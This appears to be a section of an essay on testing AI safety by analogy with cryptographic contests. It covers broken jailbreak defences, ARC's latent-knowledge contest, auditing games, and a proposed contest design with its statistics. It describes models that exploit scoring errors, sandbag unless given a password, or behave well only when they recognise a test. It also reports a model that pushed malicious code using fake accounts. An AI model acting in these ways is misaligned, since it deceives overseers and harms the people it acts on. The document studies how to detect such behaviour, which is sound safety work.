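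Language models make such a record harder to build. An attacker can send any text, so there is no natural limit like the 8/256 allowed for changes to each pixel in an image. In some studies the attacker may also retrain the model. Automated searches outperformed people at finding bad inputs for image models, but Rando and colleagues found that people still devised the best attacks on language models. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a second team may be unable to repeat the first team's attack.

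In late 2025 Milad Nasr, Carlini and others tested 12 defences against jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and similar attacks. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates close to zero. Carlini is an author of all four of these studies, from 2018 to 2025. Because the field depends so heavily on a few attackers, many of its defences have probably not been examined.

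Rando and colleagues say that worst-case security has barely improved, though they accept that models may fail less often on average. They are responding to the opposing view that researchers have simply moved from toy problems to real ones, and that newer models are harder to attack. They recommend studying small, precisely defined problems as well as realistic ones. For example, they mention the possibility of letting the attacker add only a fixed-length prefix to a request. This would restore something like the limit on pixels, and an analyst could report the longest prefix a model had withstood.

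### The latent-knowledge contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, has run a public contest for alignment proposals on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it has worked out even when people can't check. ARC's main example is an AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The system's prediction may take account of the picture, but its human trainers see only a diamond on the screen.

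Suppose the trainers add a component that answers questions, and reward it when its answers look right to them. It could earn the reward by reporting what the system has worked out about the diamond, or by predicting what a person watching the camera would believe. Training can't distinguish these two methods, because they give the same answers wherever the trainers can tell what happened. They give different answers when the thief's trick succeeds.

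ARC looked for solutions on paper by alternating between two roles, a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method, and the breaker describes a plausible training outcome in which that method still produces the component that predicts human beliefs. The builder then revises the method to rule out that case, and the breaker looks for another. Each round is quick and cheap because nobody has to train a model.

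In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to act as builders and submit proposals. It received 197 and awarded $274,000 in total, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. An earlier evaluation of 30 proposals from 25 people had led to awards totalling $70,000 for eight of them. ARC paid for ideas that its published counterexamples did not already rule out, then gave counterexamples to the main groups of ideas.

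The contest was better at eliminating proposals than at building confidence in one. It had an agreed sign of a break, but ARC's staff decided whether a breaker's story was plausible. A cryptographer who describes an impractical attack can calculate how much computation it would need, and others can check the calculation. ARC's breakers had nothing similar to calculate. Most of them also worked for ARC, so if a proposal had survived, outsiders would have known only that a small team couldn't think of a counterexample. Schneier raises the same objection about designers who can't break their own ciphers.

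### Auditing games

An auditing game tests how well people can find faults in a model. One team plants a fault and another tries to find it, so the organisers know the right answer. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the automated scoring system that had rewarded its answers during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three discovered it. The fourth, which could use the model but could not see its weights or training data, did not.

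*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the game harder. A model sandbags when it performs worse on a test than it could, which matters because developers use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide what safeguards a model needs. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) prepared five models. Two gave worse answers on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were decoys that did not sandbag, and the red team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

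To make the planted faults measurable, the rules required the password to raise a sandbagging model's score on at least one test by ten percentage points, which proved that the model had the ability. A decoy could not score more than five points below the model it came from. To win, the blue team had to be at least 90 per cent confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging, be at most 50 per cent confident that any decoy was, and give evidence that a referee found clear enough.

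The blue team first spent up to 160 person-hours reading answers, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, because it missed one of the two sandbagging models and accused all three decoys of sandbagging. It was then given another 80 person-hours and allowed to retrain the models, and it classified two correctly, the same score it would have got by accusing all five.

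Retraining on a single correct worked example was enough to restore the full performance of both sandbagging models. But it sometimes improved the decoys too, so the blue team could not treat improvement as proof of sandbagging. A developer who only wants an accurate capability score could retrain every model this way without needing to know which ones were sandbagging.

Taylor and colleagues give no statistical guarantees, because they had only ten models, including five from a practice game, and one blue team. The red team also planted the faults by training the models directly. A model that started sandbagging on its own might be easier to catch, if it wrote down its reasons, or harder, if it resisted attempts to reveal its abilities. Still, the game gives some idea of how much to trust an audit that finds no faults. If a team misses planted faults, or reports faults in every model, its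 audit is weak evidence about a model whose condition is unknown.

### The dispute over security mindset

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the alignment problem, has argued since at least 2017 that AI developers need what Schneier calls a security mindset. He distinguishes it from ordinary paranoia. An ordinarily paranoid engineer imagines a thief stealing the file of users' passwords and encrypts it. An engineer with a security mindset stores only hashes of the passwords, so the system doesn't need to keep any password secret. The aim is to rely on as few assumptions as possible, instead of adding a defence against each attack that comes to mind. Yudkowsky thinks AI needs this approach because a capable system searches through a huge number of possible actions and may find one that its developers never considered.

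Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, disagreed in a 2023 reply to Yudkowsky. He argued that computer security is unusual because intelligent adversaries search for flaws in every design, whereas training an AI system normally involves no such adversary. Neural networks also tolerate changes that would ruin a cipher. For example, swapping two neighbouring layers of a large network often does little harm, but removing one step from a cipher may make it easy to break.

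Pope is right that a model doesn't begin as its developers' enemy, and a well-aligned model would have no reason to look for holes in its own training. But flaws can come to light without an enemy. Training rewards whatever scores well, and the model that Marks and colleagues built shows what can happen when the scoring contains errors. Cotra similarly argues that outsiders find it hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on published alignment benchmarks. Human attackers also target models once companies release them, and defending against those attackers is literally a security problem.

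The tolerance Pope describes is a reason to expect small mistakes in training to have small effects. It is less reassuring about rare inputs. Image classifiers also tolerate a lot of random noise, yet they fail when someone chooses the noise to fool them.

### When the target can recognise a test

A language model may behave differently in a test than in use, because it can pick up signs that it is being tested. The organizers of a cipher contest don't have to guard against this, because a cipher such as AES gives the same output in a laboratory as in a bank.

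In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. AISI later replayed the scenario with other models. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also stated more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The attack rate alone can't settle this, because either one would lower it.

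In March 2026, METR (2026) saw a risk that Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested had weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment of it, and Anthropic's August report lists the same concern among its limitations. Evaluators often detect such awareness by reading the reasoning a model writes out, but this method is becoming less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A model could therefore recognise a test without leaving any written sign.

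A model can also pass because it isn't capable enough to fail. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact their review, although it made no redactions.

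METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also based its earlier verdict of low risk partly on limited capabilities. This kind of argument gets weaker as models improve, and it requires tests that show where a model's abilities end. When METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, it could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from the results, though it still thought the model probably could not carry out whole research projects lasting several weeks. A cipher's long record of failed attacks does not lose relevance in this way, because the cipher does not grow more capable.

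### A draft contest

An organiser could combine the rules of the AES competition with the planted faults of an auditing game. A first version might work like this:

1. **Entry.** Each team submits a training method and an exact claim. For example, it might claim that a model trained this way will delete a protected file in fewer than one in a thousand attempts, whatever 200 words an attacker adds to the task. The organiser applies the method to several openly available models of different sizes, publishes the resulting weights and freezes them for a year. A team that changes its method has to start the year again.
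2. **Capability check.** The organiser trains a second copy of each model to delete the file on purpose. If that copy can't do it, the original gets no credit for leaving the file alone.
3. **Graded attacks.** Attackers may add 20 words in the easiest grade to defend, then 200, then 2,000. In two further grades they can read the weights or retrain the model. The security margin is the distance between the grade a team claimed and the strongest grade its model survived.
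4. **Planted faults.** The organiser also prepares 40 altered models, 20 with a hidden fault and 20 with only harmless oddities. Auditors have to say which are which.
5. **Scoring.** An attacker submits a program, and the organiser runs it in a fresh copy of the environment. The attack counts as a break if the file disappears more often than the team claimed it would. Nobody has to judge whether a piece of text is harmful.
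6. **Publication.** Every attacker and auditor reports the methods tried, the hours worked and the computing used, whether or not anything succeeded. Designers see dangerous findings first.

The blue team in Taylor and colleagues' game had 32 person-hours per model in its first phase. At that rate, auditing 40 models would take 1,280 person-hours, or about two months for a team of four. That is feasible, but it is far less attention than a finalist in a cipher contest gets.

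Suppose a team finds 18 of the 20 planted faults and accuses only one of the harmless models. With 95 per cent confidence, the team's true rate of finding such faults is at least about 72 per cent. If the team then finds nothing in an entry, that is real evidence that the entry has no similar fault. But people can only plant faults they have thought of, and the team's success rate may be much lower for a fault that arose by accident.

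Protecting a file is also a narrow goal, and a method could achieve it without making a model trustworthy in general. Organisers would have to add other goals and check that success on some predicts success on others. They would also have to repeat the contest with more capable models, because a method's record on current models might not apply to later ones. A model that can recognise the contest's environment may behave well there but not in ordinary use.

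### What 300 clean trials support

Suppose an organiser runs an entry 300 times and it never fails. If each run has an independent chance *p* of failing, the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)^300. This drops to 5 per cent when *p* is 0.0099, so the organiser can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately the same limit.

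A rate just under 1 per cent would still allow almost 10,000 failures in a million uses. Supporting a claim that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. Anthropic's wider search found four serious incidents in about 481 million transcripts. Many of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity to cause one, but 300 trials would be very unlikely to reveal incidents that rare.

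The 1 per cent limit also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If they consist of 30 small variations on each of ten tasks, they may provide little more evidence than ten trials would, and the limit rises to about 26 per cent. If all 300 tasks are different, but the model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well when it does, only 30 trials provide evidence about its behaviour elsewhere, and the limit is about 9.5 per cent. If the model recognises every test, the trials set no limit on its failure rate elsewhere.

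The calculation doesn't apply to an adaptive attacker, who doesn't choose inputs at random. Suppose one input in a billion always makes the model fail. Three hundred random inputs would miss it with a probability of 99.99997 per cent. But an attacker who learns from each response can move towards that input step by step and, after finding it, make the model fail at will.

For the same reason, no cryptographer would argue that AES is secure by testing 300 random keys and reporting that none worked. A contest would do better to report how much effort attackers had spent, which attacks had failed and which had succeeded. If ten teams had spent 12,800 hours on an entry, the organiser might report that nobody had broken it with 200 added words, that two teams had broken it with 2,000, and that retraining had defeated it within a day. Those figures wouldn't give a probability of failure, but later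 attackers would know which results they had to beat.
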